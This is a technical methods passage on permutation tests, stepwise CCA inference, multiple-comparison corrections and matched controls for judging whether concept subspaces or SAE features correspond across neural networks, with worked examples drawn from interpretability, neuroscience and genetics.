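Shuffling reorders the rows of Y without changing them, so anything we can compute from Y alone, ignoring row order, stays the same, including the number of dimensions, the variance along each direction, and the extreme values. If a network sorts sentences about sport, politics and cooking into three clusters, the shuffled table still has three clusters of the same sizes and shapes. Keeping this structure is the main advantage over a baseline of random Gaussian numbers, which would have none of it.

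The shuffle breaks only the link between a sentence's row in X and its row in Y, but that link includes everything the two rows share, including anything unrelated to emotion. Suppose both networks represent sentence length and the two emotion subspaces each pick up a little of it. The paired rows then correspond, so with enough sentences p will be as low as the number of shuffles allows, even if the networks represent emotions in completely different ways.

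A single row can make the result significant. Suppose one sentence out of 1,000 produces activations so large in both networks that it determines the main direction in each table. With k = 1, the score is close to 1. Only shuffles that leave that sentence in place score as high, and about one in 1,000 do, so p will be around 0.002. The test has correctly found a correspondence, but only for one sentence. Removing the largest rows and running the test again would reveal this.

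### Rows that are not exchangeable

The test fails when neighbouring rows resemble each other regardless of the other network. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences from 50 documents, two unrelated networks have a mean correlation of about 0.57. Shuffling all the rows scatters each document's sentences across the table, so the shuffled scores average only about 0.12. The observed score will be far above all of them, and the test will almost always give the smallest possible p-value even though the networks are unrelated.

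Tokens are usually less independent than sentences because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. A table of 10,000 tokens from 20 texts may be closer to 20 independent observations than to 10,000.

Near-duplicate prompts cause the same problem. To study months, a researcher might write 50 templates such as "The month after ___ is" and fill each with all twelve months, giving 600 prompts. If the activations depend mainly on the month, there are effectively only twelve distinct rows. With k = 5, unrelated networks would then have a mean correlation of about 0.60, while shuffling all 600 rows would give an estimated chance level of about 0.08.

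When SAE features are the rows, several features may respond to the same word. Suppose that 24 emotion features consist of three for each of eight words, and that the three features for a word have nearly the same decoder vector. Any sensible matching will pair "joy" features with "joy" features, so both tables contain the same eight groups. With k = 5, unrelated models would score roughly 0.8, but an ordinary shuffle would put the chance level at about 0.4. (How close real features come to this depends on how similar their decoder vectors are, which is easy to check.)

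Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume exchangeability and that grouped samples need restricted shuffles. Any comparison of language models on natural text is likely to need a restricted shuffle.

### Shuffling blocks and shuffling within strata

A restricted shuffle uses only reorderings that preserve the structure of the data. The proof still works if the allowed reorderings form a group and, under the null hypothesis, they don't change the data's joint distribution. Two kinds of restriction cover most cases.

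A block shuffle moves whole documents. The 20 sentences of one document trade places with the 20 sentences of another, in their original order. Because this keeps each document intact, the shuffled scores include the inflation that comes from similar sentences. In the example above, they would average 0.57, the correct baseline. The blocks need to be the same size, so the simplest design takes the same number of sentences from every document.

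A stratified shuffle reorders rows only within groups, called strata. If the strata are documents, each sentence can swap only with others from its own document. Every shuffle preserves the correspondence between documents, so that correspondence can't count as evidence. If the activations depend only on the document, every shuffled score equals the observed one and p is 1.

Strata can also hold a confounding variable roughly constant. A researcher who suspects that sentence length explains the similarity can sort the sentences into narrow length bands and shuffle within each band. Every shuffled table then pairs sentences of similar length, so a low p-value is evidence of correspondence beyond length.

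| Shuffle | What stays paired | What a low p-value is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| All rows | Nothing | Some correspondence, if the rows are exchangeable |
| Whole documents | Position within the document | Correspondence between documents or between their sentences |
| Within documents | Documents | Correspondence between sentences beyond the document they share |
| Within bands of length | Approximate length | Correspondence beyond length |

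Every month prompt template contains every month, so to test whether the networks arrange the months alike, the analyst should choose one random order of the twelve months and apply it in all 50 templates. This is a block shuffle with months as blocks. Choosing a new order for each template would scatter the near-duplicates again and bring back the false positives. For the emotion features, the blocks would be words, so the three "joy" features would move together.

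One long text has no natural blocks, so an analyst can instead rotate one table, moving every row down by the same random number of places and wrapping the end round to the beginning. Rice's time shifts of stock returns use a similar idea. Rotations form a group and keep nearly all neighbouring rows together, but the method assumes that the text's statistical properties are the same throughout.

Restricted shuffles are standard in brain imaging, where participants are often siblings. *Topography and behavioral relevance of the global signal in the human brain* (Li, Bolt and colleagues, 2019) used CCA to relate brain scans to behaviour. The study shuffled participants' behavioural scores 10,000 times in ways that respected family structure, rerunning the CCA after each shuffle.

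Restricting the shuffle makes the test weaker. Five documents have only 120 possible orders, so p cannot fall below 0.008, and even with 50 documents the test has roughly the power of a test with 50 rows. The extra sentences never contained as much information as their number suggested, so this isn't really a loss. A simpler option is to keep one sentence per document and use the ordinary shuffle. Collecting more documents is better than collecting more sentences from each.

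### Counting the shared dimensions

Shuffling the rows and comparing mean correlations tests whether two networks share anything, but researchers often want to know how many dimensions they share. *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) shows that comparing each canonical correlation with its counterpart in each shuffle (the second with the second, the third with the third) and counting how many are significant is invalid for every correlation after the first.

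Suppose that two networks share exactly one dimension. The first canonical correlation captures it, and the second is the best alignment that CCA can find in the remaining noise. In a shuffled table nothing is shared, so the first correlation is the best alignment in the noise and the second is only the second best. An analyst who compares the observed second correlation with the shuffled ones is comparing a best alignment with second-best ones, so the observed value looks too high. Winkler and colleagues explain that a simple shuffle simulates the null hypothesis that no dimension is shared, but the test of the second correlation needs a null hypothesis in which the first dimension is shared.

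Their correction works step by step:

1. Run CCA once and replace the columns of each table with its canonical variables, the weighted sums that CCA found, in order. If one table is wider, add columns for its leftover directions so that it spans the same space as before.
2. To test the first correlation, shuffle the rows of one table and run CCA again, as usual.
3. To test the second, delete the first canonical variable from both tables, then shuffle and run CCA on what remains. To test the third, delete the first two, and so on.
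4. Replace each p-value with the largest p-value up to that point, and stop at the first one above the threshold.

For example, if the five p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.03, 0.21 and 0.04, step 4 changes the last one to 0.21. The analyst would conclude that the networks share at least three dimensions. Without step 4, a weaker correlation could count as significant even though a stronger one did not, which makes no sense. For the same reason, Winkler and colleagues advise against applying false discovery rate corrections to the separate p-values of canonical correlations.

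The simulation tested the methods on 2,000 pairs of unrelated tables, with 2,000 shuffles for each pair. Every table had 100 rows, and each pair had one table with 16 columns and one with 20. The second correlation should count only if the first has passed, so its false positive rate should be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

| False positives | Target | Simple shuffle, separate p-values | Stepwise correction |
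|---|---|---|---|
| First correlation | 5% | 4.70% | 4.70% |
| Second correlation | 0.25% | 4.60% | 0.25% |
| Third correlation | 0.01% | 4.60% | 0.00% |
| At least one | 5% | 18.30% | 4.70% |

The simple shuffle is fine for the first correlation. The 18.30% comes from running many separate tests, and replacing each p-value with the largest so far lowers it to 4.70%, even without the stepwise part. But the second correlation's rate is still 3.40%, over ten times its target. These tables share nothing, so the simulation doesn't show how much worse the simple shuffle gets when the first dimension is real.

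Leaving out the leftover directions in step 1 raised the false positive rate for the first correlation to 91%, because it makes the shuffled scores too low. The average squared correlation expected by chance is q/N. In the real comparison, the wider table has 20 dimensions, so this average is 20/99, or 0.20. Without the leftover directions, the shuffled table has only 16 dimensions, so the average is 16/99, or 0.16. The difference is about three times the standard deviation of the chance scores.

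A safer shortcut is to compare every canonical correlation with the shuffled values of the largest one, as Li and colleagues did. In the simulations, this produced almost no false positives after the first correlation, but it makes real correlations harder to detect. Li and colleagues found one significant pair of canonical variables, but their test may have missed others.

Even the stepwise method tends to undercount shared dimensions. Winkler and colleagues also simulated tables with weak signals spread over eight dimensions. The test found at least one shared dimension in 83% of the simulations, at least two in 42%, at least three in 13% and at least four in only 2%. Reducing each table to ten principal components first raised these figures to 96%, 72%, 32% and 7%, because the signals lay mostly in the large components. A concept's signal may not. So "three significant dimensions" is a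 lower bound on the number two networks share, and with 100 rows the true number could be much higher.

The detection rate also depends on the test statistic. The figures above come from Wilks' statistic, which adds up −ln(1 − r²) over all the correlations not yet removed. Roy's statistic uses only the largest of them. With the weak signals in eight dimensions, and no reduction to principal components, Roy's statistic detected a first shared dimension in 37% of simulations, compared with 83% for Wilks'. With one strong shared dimension, Roy's statistic had the higher rate, 58% compared with 42%. An analyst should choose the statistic before seeing the results, based on whether the concept is likely to involve one shared direction or many.

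### Regressing out nuisance variables

Instead of shuffling within bands of length, a researcher might remove the effect of length by regression. The researcher predicts each column from sentence length, token frequency and other nuisance variables, and keeps only the residuals, the part that the prediction misses. Doing this to both tables and then shuffling as usual can produce many false positives. In simulations with 100 unrelated rows and 15 nuisance variables, Winkler and colleagues found a false positive rate of 84% for the first correlation.

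The cause is again a difference in the space available. Removing 15 nuisance variables and the mean confines the columns of both tables to the same 84 dimensions, so two unrelated tables have an average squared correlation of 20/84, or 0.24. Shuffling the residuals moves the columns of Y out of that space. They can now point anywhere in the 99 dimensions of centred columns, and the average falls to 20/99, or 0.20. That looks like a small difference, but it's nearly three standard deviations. (Subtracting the mean alone causes no trouble, because a column that sums to zero still does so after a shuffle.)

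Adding rows lowers the false positive rate, but slowly. With 20 nuisance variables, the rate was 97% for 100 rows, 42% for 200, 12% for 500 and still 8% for 1,000. The problem didn't appear when Winkler and colleagues removed an unrelated set of variables from each table. But comparisons of networks normally use the same sentences for both, so researchers remove the same lengths and frequencies from both tables.

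Winkler and colleagues repair the test with either of two existing methods. The Huh–Jhun method rewrites the residuals in coordinates of the smaller space, which gives a table with 84 rows instead of 100, and shuffles those rows. The canonical correlations don't change, and the false positive rate in the simulation was 5.1%. However, the new rows are mixtures of the original sentences, so the analyst can no longer keep documents together. The Theil method drops as many sentences as there are nuisance variables (including the mean) and computes residuals for the remaining ones. Its false positive rate was 4.9%, and it works with block shuffles, but the result depends somewhat on which sentences the analyst drops.

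Both methods produce too many false positives when the data contain very extreme values. For data from a distribution with infinite variance, the false positive rate was 15% with Huh–Jhun and 11% with Theil, compared with 4% for the ordinary shuffle without nuisance variables. Moderately heavy tails caused no problem. Some activations in language models are very large, so analysts should check for extreme rows before regressing out nuisance variables.

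If the nuisance variable is a category, such as topic, a simpler method is to subtract each topic's mean and shuffle only within topics. The topic means remain zero after each shuffle, so the columns stay in the smaller space.

### Testing many concepts

Studies of representations usually test several concepts. If a researcher tests 20 concepts that have no real correspondence, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Several standard corrections address this, but they control different error rates.

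The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, m. Holm's method controls the same chance but is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and counts the i smallest p-values as significant.

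Suppose the p-values for five concepts are 0.001 for months, 0.008 for weekdays, 0.012 for emotions, 0.03 for colours and 0.20 for countries. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, so only months and weekdays pass. Emotions also pass under Holm's method, since 0.012 is below 0.05/3. Colours pass as well under Benjamini–Hochberg, because 0.03 is below 0.04. Holm's method suits a paper that makes a separate claim about each concept, since each claim should be reliable individually. Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for a survey of hundreds of concepts, where readers can tolerate a few errors. Gröger and colleagues used it for their 204 pairs of vision and language models.

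All these corrections require small p-values, which take many shuffles to obtain. With 1,000 shuffles, p can't go below about 0.001, so if there are more than 50 concepts, no concept can pass Bonferroni's threshold, however strong its correspondence. For 200 concepts, the analyst needs at least 3,999 shuffles per concept, and preferably several times that.

Most of this computation would go to concepts that are clearly not significant. *Age and diet shape the genetic architecture of body weight*, a study of mouse genetics, avoids this by stopping the shuffles for each genetic variant once ten shuffled values have matched or exceeded the observed one, or after 100 million shuffles. Under this rule, a concept with a p-value near 0.5 would need only about 20 shuffles, which leaves more computing time for concepts that might be significant.

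Subspaces for related concepts such as "joy" and "gratitude" probably share directions, so their tests tend to succeed or fail together, which makes Bonferroni and Holm stricter than necessary. If all the concepts use the same sentences, the analyst can apply each shuffle to every concept at once. The analyst then converts each concept's real and shuffled scores to standard deviations above that concept's average, and records the highest value across concepts in each shuffle. A concept passes if its real value exceeds 95% of these maxima. The maxima reflect how much the concepts overlap because every concept gets the same shuffle.

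Whichever correction the researcher uses, m has to count every concept tested. Someone who tries 30 concepts and writes about the three with the lowest p-values has run 30 tests, and a reader who sees only those three cannot make the correction.

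## Controls matched for dimension and for feature statistics

A shuffle test detects only whether the rows of two tables correspond, so if two networks are broadly alike, almost any two tables with correctly paired rows will pass it. Suppose two language models both spread their variance evenly over the same 50 dimensions, so that each model's activations are a linear function of the other's. We pick a random 20-dimensional subspace in each model and project 1,001 sentences onto both. The two column spaces are random 20-dimensional subspaces of one 50-dimensional space, so their mean squared canonical correlation averages 20/50, or 0.40. Shuffled pairs average 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so even a score of 0.03 would be about seven standard deviations above the shuffled mean.

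Adding sentences widens the gap. With 10,001 sentences, the shuffled average falls to 0.002, while the random subspaces still score 0.40. In these models, a shuffle test would therefore give both emotion subspaces and random subspaces the lowest p-value that the number of shuffles allows.

Geneticists face the same problem when they test whether a set of genes is linked to a trait. *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis* distinguishes two null hypotheses. The self-contained null concerns only the genes in the set, and researchers test it by comparing the real trait with random ones. The competitive null compares the set with the remaining genes. If a disease changes the activity of half of all genes, nearly every set will give a significant result on the self-contained test, so the competitive test is more informative. Shuffling the pairs is a self-contained test, so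 a researcher who wants to show that a concept matters also needs a competitive test, which runs the same comparison on other subspaces or features.

The table lists the main controls, roughly from weakest to strictest.

| Control | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random subspaces of dimension k | The two concept subspaces point in unrelated directions |
| Random subspaces drawn in proportion to variance | They are related only because both lie where the activations vary most |
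| Random groups of paired features | The concept's pairs are a random draw from all pairs |
| Groups matched on pairing correlation, firing frequency and norm | The concept's pairs are a random draw from pairs with similar statistics |
| Other concepts of equal size | The concept is no more similar across networks than a typical concept |
| The same procedure on random networks | The score doesn't depend on what the networks learned |

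### Uniformly random subspaces

We can draw a uniformly random k-dimensional subspace by filling a d × k matrix with independent standard Gaussian numbers, where d is the layer's width, and finding an orthonormal basis for its columns. The calculation is simplest when two networks share coordinates, because we can then measure the angles between their subspaces directly. A base model and its fine-tuned version share coordinates because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only a little.

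The usual measure of overlap is the mean squared cosine of the principal angles. Two random k-dimensional subspaces in d dimensions have an expected overlap of k/d, by the same argument that gave q/N for canonical correlations. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) states this as a proposition and reports that the average over 200 simulated pairs agrees with it to three decimals. For d = 4,096 and k = 20, the expected overlap is 0.005, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. An overlap of 0.01 would be about fifteen standard deviations above chance, but few people would call two subspaces with 1% overlap similar.

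The chance level isn't always so low. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), which studies how language models represent words, uses the same formula and includes representations only 8 units wide, where one direction has a chance overlap of 0.125. The median measured overlap was 0.169, and only 9% of runs fell outside the range containing 95% of chance values.

At the width of a modern language model, almost everything beats this control. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) measured the overlap between the top ten directions for different concepts within a single model. Sentiment and political leaning overlapped by about 0.19, and sentiment and depression by about 0.34. The paper describes these overlaps as low, which is reasonable on a scale from 0 to 1. But for any layer at least 1,000 units wide, k/d is at most 0.01, so even sentiment and politics overlap by at least 19 times the chance level.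 (Centring matters here too. If both subspaces contain the model's average activation, that one shared direction adds 0.1 to the overlap when k = 10.)

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares subspaces within one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Nadaf used the differences in activations to extract a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four subject areas, including code and sport. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, which is 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120. This ratio depends heavily on the layer's width, and identical subspaces would have scored 1,280. Subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlapped by 0.801, or about 1,025 times chance. The combined persona subspace and the combined style subspace,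 which Nadaf argues are mostly distinct, still overlapped by over 100 times chance.

Angles can be misleading in the same way. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found an average angle of about 88.7 degrees between random subspaces in a space of roughly 4,000 dimensions. An average of 80 degrees would be far outside the chance range, even though it is close to perpendicular.

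A uniformly random control is still worth running, since a result that doesn't exceed it has no support. Exceeding it shows only that the two subspaces are not scattered uniformly over the whole space, which is never the case for activations anyway, so it is very little evidence about the concept.

### Random subspaces that follow the variance

A layer with 4,096 units may have most of its variance in a few dozen directions. Concept subspaces come from activations, so they tend to lie among those directions and overlap for that reason alone. A better control uses random subspaces that favor the same directions, for example the span of k random vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

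Neuroscientists have used this kind of control for a decade. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another while the monkeys prepared and then made reaches. The researchers computed the top ten principal components of the activity during preparation and, separately, during movement. Their alignment index is the preparatory variance that the ten movement components capture, divided by the amount that the ten preparatory components capture. It is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide.

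Elsayed and colleagues found that the index for the preparatory and movement subspaces was close to zero in both monkeys. This might have looked unremarkable against uniformly random subspaces, which would have given about 0.1. They instead estimated the neurons' covariance over the whole task and sampled 10,000 random subspaces according to it. These gave a higher index than the real data, so the preparatory and movement subspaces were closer to perpendicular than expected by chance. Motor-cortex researchers still use this comparison. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* reports an index well below the random one, both in recordings and in a simulated network.

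For language models, the usual concern is the opposite, that a high overlap only reflects variance concentrated in a few directions. Suppose the variance in our 4,096-dimensional layer is spread evenly over 50 directions. Random subspaces drawn to match that variance then fall uniformly within a 50-dimensional space, so the expected overlap for k = 20 is 20/50, or 0.4, instead of 20/4,096, or about 0.005.

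Variance is rarely so even, but we can extend the formula. Let π_i be the average share of the i-th principal direction that lies inside a random draw, so that π_i = 1 means every draw contains the whole direction. These shares add up to k. The average projection matrix is then diagonal in the principal directions, with the shares as its entries, and two independent draws have

expected overlap = (π_1² + π_2² + …) / k.

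If all d shares equal k/d, this gives k/d again, and unequal shares raise it. A good approximation for the shares is π_i = λ_i/(λ_i + c), where λ_i is the variance along direction i and c is the number that makes the shares sum to k.

For example, if the variances over all 4,096 directions fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the expected overlap for k = 20 is about 0.12. That's 24 times k/d, though well below 0.4. Simulating a few hundred pairs of subspaces takes little time and is safer than estimating the overlap by dividing k by an "effective dimension". A common choice for the effective dimension is the participation ratio, the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. Here it equals 48, which would put the expected overlap at 0.42, more than three times too high.

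The choice of null also affects any corrected score. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) adjusts the overlap between concept and language subspaces for random overlap. Suppose we observe an overlap of 0.45 and rescale it so that 0 is the random average and 1 is a perfect match. The rescaled overlap is still 0.45 if the random average is 0.005, but it falls to 0.08 if the random average is 0.4.

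When a method compares activations across the rows of the activation matrices, as CCA does, even uniformly random subspaces partly reflect the variance of the activations, because projecting onto a random direction gives a column in which the high-variance directions contribute most. This is why the random subspaces in the opening example scored 0.40 regardless of layer width. It also helps explain a second baseline in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap*. The random subspaces there were almost perpendicular by angle, but activations projected onto a random subspace had a CKA similarity of up to about 0.2 with activations projected onto the subspace under study.

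Matching random subspaces for variance does not control for the fact that the two emotion subspaces were built from the same concept by the same method, while the random ones are unrelated to each other. If the networks are similar throughout, any two subspaces built in the same way will match better than two random ones, whatever the concept. A control for this has to use subspaces that correspond across the two networks.

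### Random groups of features, with and without their partners

When the rows are SAE features, other matched pairs of features can serve as controls. Suppose the matching procedure has produced 5,000 pairs, 24 of which relate to emotions. A researcher can draw 24 other pairs at random, compute the score in the same way, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value formula from the shuffle test applies, with control groups in place of shuffles.

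The control has to sample features in matched pairs, one from each network. If the researcher draws 24 features from each network separately, row 7 of one table is unrelated to row 7 of the other, just as it would be after a shuffle. With k = 10, both procedures give the same average squared correlation, 0.43. A concept that passes the shuffle test will almost always pass this one, so the second test adds almost no evidence.

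The two versions are easy to confuse in a written description because both compare "random feature subsets of the same size". Lan and colleagues ran a random-subset test alongside their shuffles, but it is unclear from their description whether the subsets kept their pairing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) is clearer. One of its controls takes 128 features and gives each one the match of another feature in the sample, so it clearly tests whether the matching matters, not which features are in the group.

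For networks that share coordinates, two independently drawn subspaces are the counterpart of separately drawn groups. Fine-tuning may leave most of a layer nearly unchanged, so emotion subspaces from the base and fine-tuned models might overlap by 0.95. That is far above k/d, or even 0.4, but every other subspace may overlap just as much. A paired control would build a subspace from each of several random word lists in both models, using the same method as for emotions, and measure the overlap between the two subspaces for each list. If these overlaps also average 0.95, fine-tuning has preserved the emotion subspace about as well as the others. The same control works for unrelated networks when the rows are sentences.

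Random features are also more realistic controls than random directions. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) studies attempts to stop a language model from revealing personal information by changing the strength of selected SAE features. A uniformly random direction is nearly perpendicular to the region where activations lie, so moving activations along it might disrupt predictions more than a real feature would, for reasons unrelated to personal information. The paper therefore added a control that replaces each selected feature's direction with those of 20 other active features from the same SAE, at the same magnitude.

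However, features within a concept tend to resemble each other, while randomly drawn ones mostly don't. Geneticists have the same problem with the competitive test. *A Biological Evaluation of Six Gene Set Analysis Methods* cites a warning in Goeman and Bühlmann's review that drawing random genes wrongly assumes that genes are independent, which can cause serious errors in p-values. In the earlier example, with three emotion features for each of eight words, unrelated models scored roughly 0.8 because of the near-duplicates. Random groups of 24 distinct features would score about 0.4 and make the emotion score look exceptional. A fair control would draw eight other words with three features each.

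The concept and its controls also need the same k, because choosing k by a variance threshold would keep fewer directions for a group of similar features than for a random group.

### Matching on feature statistics

Because emotion features respond to common words, they may fire more often than the average feature. The researcher then has more data for choosing their partners, and the matches may be better as a result. A control group should therefore match the concept on at least three statistics:

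- Pairing correlation, which is how strongly the activations of the two partners correlate. Poorly chosen partners make the rows correspond less well.
- Firing frequency, the share of tokens on which a feature is active, measured in both networks.
- Norm. SVCCA's truncation favours directions with large variance, so long rows have more influence on what it keeps. Many SAEs give every decoder vector a length of one, in which case the researcher can match on typical activation strength instead.

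*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows how to match on firing frequency. The study compared one quarter of each SAE's features with the other three quarters. It ranked all active features by frequency and matched each feature in the first group to the unmatched feature in the second with the nearest rank. It rejected matches whose ranks differed by more than a set limit, called a caliper. A caliper of 0.05, for example, allows a difference of up to five percentile points.

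| Caliper | Features that found a match | Remaining frequency difference (in standard deviations) | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 |
| 0.20 | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 |
| 0.10 | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 |
| 0.05 | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 |

Strict matching almost removed the difference in frequency but discarded nearly half the features. The gap under study also widened, so differences in frequency had not caused it. Losing half the features would be a serious problem for a concept with only 24, because the remaining 12 might not represent it well. A researcher with so few features should loosen the caliper before dropping any, and report the difference in frequency that remains.

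Controls matched on one statistic can still give a misleading result if another statistic matters more. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compared the rarest tenth of an SAE's features with equally rare features from an untrained SAE, measuring how much removing each feature changed the model's output. The trained features had about 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones, a significant difference. When the researchers divided each effect by the size of the change they had made to the activations, the ratio for the same features and controls was 1.69, also significant but in the opposite direction.

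To match on several statistics, for each emotion pair the researcher can list all the non-emotion pairs that fall within the caliper on every statistic. Drawing one pair at random from each list, without reusing any, gives one control group. If the lists are short, the control groups will share many features, so 1,000 draws will contain much less information than 1,000 groups with little overlap would.

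These p-values are also less secure than those from a shuffle test. A shuffle test randomises the pairing, but features are not assigned to emotions at random. The p-value is accurate only if emotion features would be interchangeable with their controls under the null hypothesis, which requires matching them on every property that affects the score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* acknowledges that matching on frequency doesn't rule out differences in the kind of content that features respond to. A random group might combine a feature for commas with one for surnames and one for French text. The features for a concept could score higher than such a group simply because they share a meaning.

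### Other concepts of the same size

The researcher can compare a concept's score with the scores of other concepts, for example 40 concepts (tools, weather, family members and so on) collected with the same keyword procedure. Chance scores depend on the number of feature pairs, so the groups have to be equal in size. If there are 120 calendar pairs and 24 emotion pairs, the researcher can repeatedly draw 24 of the calendar pairs and average their scores. The researcher also needs to fix the list of concepts in advance, because otherwise it would be easy to pick ones that score badly.

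Few published comparisons include enough concepts for a p-value. If emotions are compared with 19 other concepts, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, even if emotions score higher than all of them. A smaller comparison can still be informative, as Nadaf's was. His persona subspaces overlapped less across subject areas than his style subspaces did, and a permutation test gave no evidence that persona was more widely shared. Nadaf considers this comparison unfair because the difference between formal and casual writing looks much the same in medicine as in code. He therefore tested whether the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace, and found that about 82% of it lies outside. His objection is reasonable, but this test doesn't show that persona is unusually consistent across subject areas, since it could be distinct from style without being so.

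Another control compares one concept in the first network with a different concept in the second. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) did this with "country" and "people" and got low scores. A low score is expected when the rows are features, because country features have no natural counterparts among people features, so the comparison is close to another shuffle. Mismatched concepts are more useful when the rows are sentences, because the sentences stay paired. A high score between the emotion subspace in one network and the calendar subspace in the other would then reveal similarity unrelated to either concept.

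How closely the control concepts relate to the one under study also matters. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, depression overlapped more with sentiment than with politics, as their meanings suggest. Emotions would be easier to distinguish from calendar terms than from personality traits. A result that holds when personality traits are the control supports a much narrower claim about emotions, but a result that doesn't hold might only mean that the two concepts share directions.

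### When the control contains the concept

A result can fail a strict control because the control includes some of what the researcher is testing for. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this in *SteerCheck* for a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Their vector was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts. They computed it by averaging the differences in activations within 128 pairs of contrasting examples. They compared its effect with the effects of 320 random directions of each of three kinds, scaling every direction to disturb the model equally on unrelated text.

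| Control directions | 95th percentile of effects | Number above the real effect of 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Real differences, each with a random sign | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The steering vector passed the first two comparisons at the 1% level but failed the third, with a corrected p-value of 0.016. The third control is the most similar to the real vector because it uses the same examples and averaging, but with randomly flipped signs. The flips should remove whatever the differences have in common, yet a quarter of these controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and all four that outperformed it had cosines above 0.80. More pairs wouldn't necessarily help, because the leftover alignment and the length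 of the random vector shrink at the same rate.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the comparison can't separate the steering vector from directions that closely resemble it. They don't regard the p-value as invalid, but they recommend publishing the cosines alongside it. The principal-component control has some of the same problem. A standard deviation of 0.34 implies that about nine-tenths of the real vector's squared length lies within those eight components.

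If variance lies evenly in 50 directions and the concept subspace occupies 20 of them, a variance-matched control contains 40% of the concept subspace on average. Researchers should therefore draw control features from outside the concept and report how much each control overlaps with it. If the controls that score highest also overlap most with the concept, failing to beat them is only weak evidence that the concept doesn't matter.

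### Random networks

All the controls so far use trained networks, so they can't show whether the similarity comes from training. Similar sentences are likely to produce similar activations in any network, trained or not. To measure this effect, a researcher can repeat the whole procedure on networks with the same architecture but random weights.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found that similarity between input images can greatly inflate CKA scores. They compared the first layers of image-recognition networks. Two networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on different images. The scrambled networks were useless for recognising images, but images that were similar as inputs stayed similar in both.

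They corrected for this by regression. They made a table of how similar every pair of images was in each network's activations, and one more table for the raw images. From each network's table they subtracted the part that the raw-image table could predict, then compared what remained. After this correction, the scrambled networks scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

In a larger test, the researchers built a null distribution from the similarities between all pairs of 50 random networks. They counted how many of 50 independently trained networks had a similarity to another trained network above the 95th percentile of this distribution. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, plain CKA detected either none of them or 28%, depending on how the weights had been randomised, while the corrected version detected all 50. Neither version detected more than a few in the deeper blocks. The deeper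 layers may really differ, since the networks were trained on different image datasets, or the test may be too weak there.

Cui and colleagues studied CKA and a related measure, so their figures don't carry over directly to CCA. But the problem comes from the shared input, which CCA on paired sentences also has.

An SAE can find apparently meaningful features in a random network, so SAEs need their own check. Lan and colleagues compared features from Pythia-70m with features from a randomised copy of the model. An alternative that takes less compute is to keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixes the decoder vectors at random values and trains only the rest of the SAE.

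A control with random networks is strict in one respect, because it repeats every step of the procedure, including any training of SAEs and matching of features. But it can't show which concept is responsible for the similarity. Trained networks resemble each other in many ways that random ones don't, so subspaces for grammar, punctuation and emotions might all score above this baseline. A claim about emotions needs both this control and one that uses matched features or other concepts.

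### Combining the results

A concept can, surprisingly, fail a shuffle test but beat a matched control. This can happen when the concept's chance level is unusually high, as in the example with three near-identical features for each word. That concept easily scores higher than random groups of distinct features, but it doesn't score higher than a shuffle that keeps each word's features together.

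In the table below, the matched control can be either paired features with similar statistics or other concepts of the same size.

| Shuffle test | Matched control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | The networks correspond, and they correspond more closely for this concept than for comparable groups. The similarity may still come from a property that the researcher did not match. |
| Passed | Failed | The networks correspond, but there is no evidence that the concept has anything to do with it. |
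| Failed | Passed | There is no evidence of correspondence. The concept group probably has near-duplicates, extreme rows or a larger retained dimension than its controls. |
| Failed | Failed | There is no evidence of correspondence. With few rows, there is little evidence against it either. |

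## When the features were matched before the test

The shuffle tests and matched controls above assume the pairing of the rows is known in advance. When the rows are SAE features, a researcher has to find the pairs first, and a large enough search will find pairs that seem to agree even if the networks are unrelated. The null distribution therefore has to account for the search.

### Ways to match features

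Lan and colleagues matched each feature to the partner whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. This matching is many-to-one, since several features can share a partner. Shared partners put identical rows in one of the tables, so that table contains less information than one with the same number of distinct rows. For one pair of Pythia layers, dropping the many-to-one pairs raised the SVCCA score from 0.03 to 0.35.

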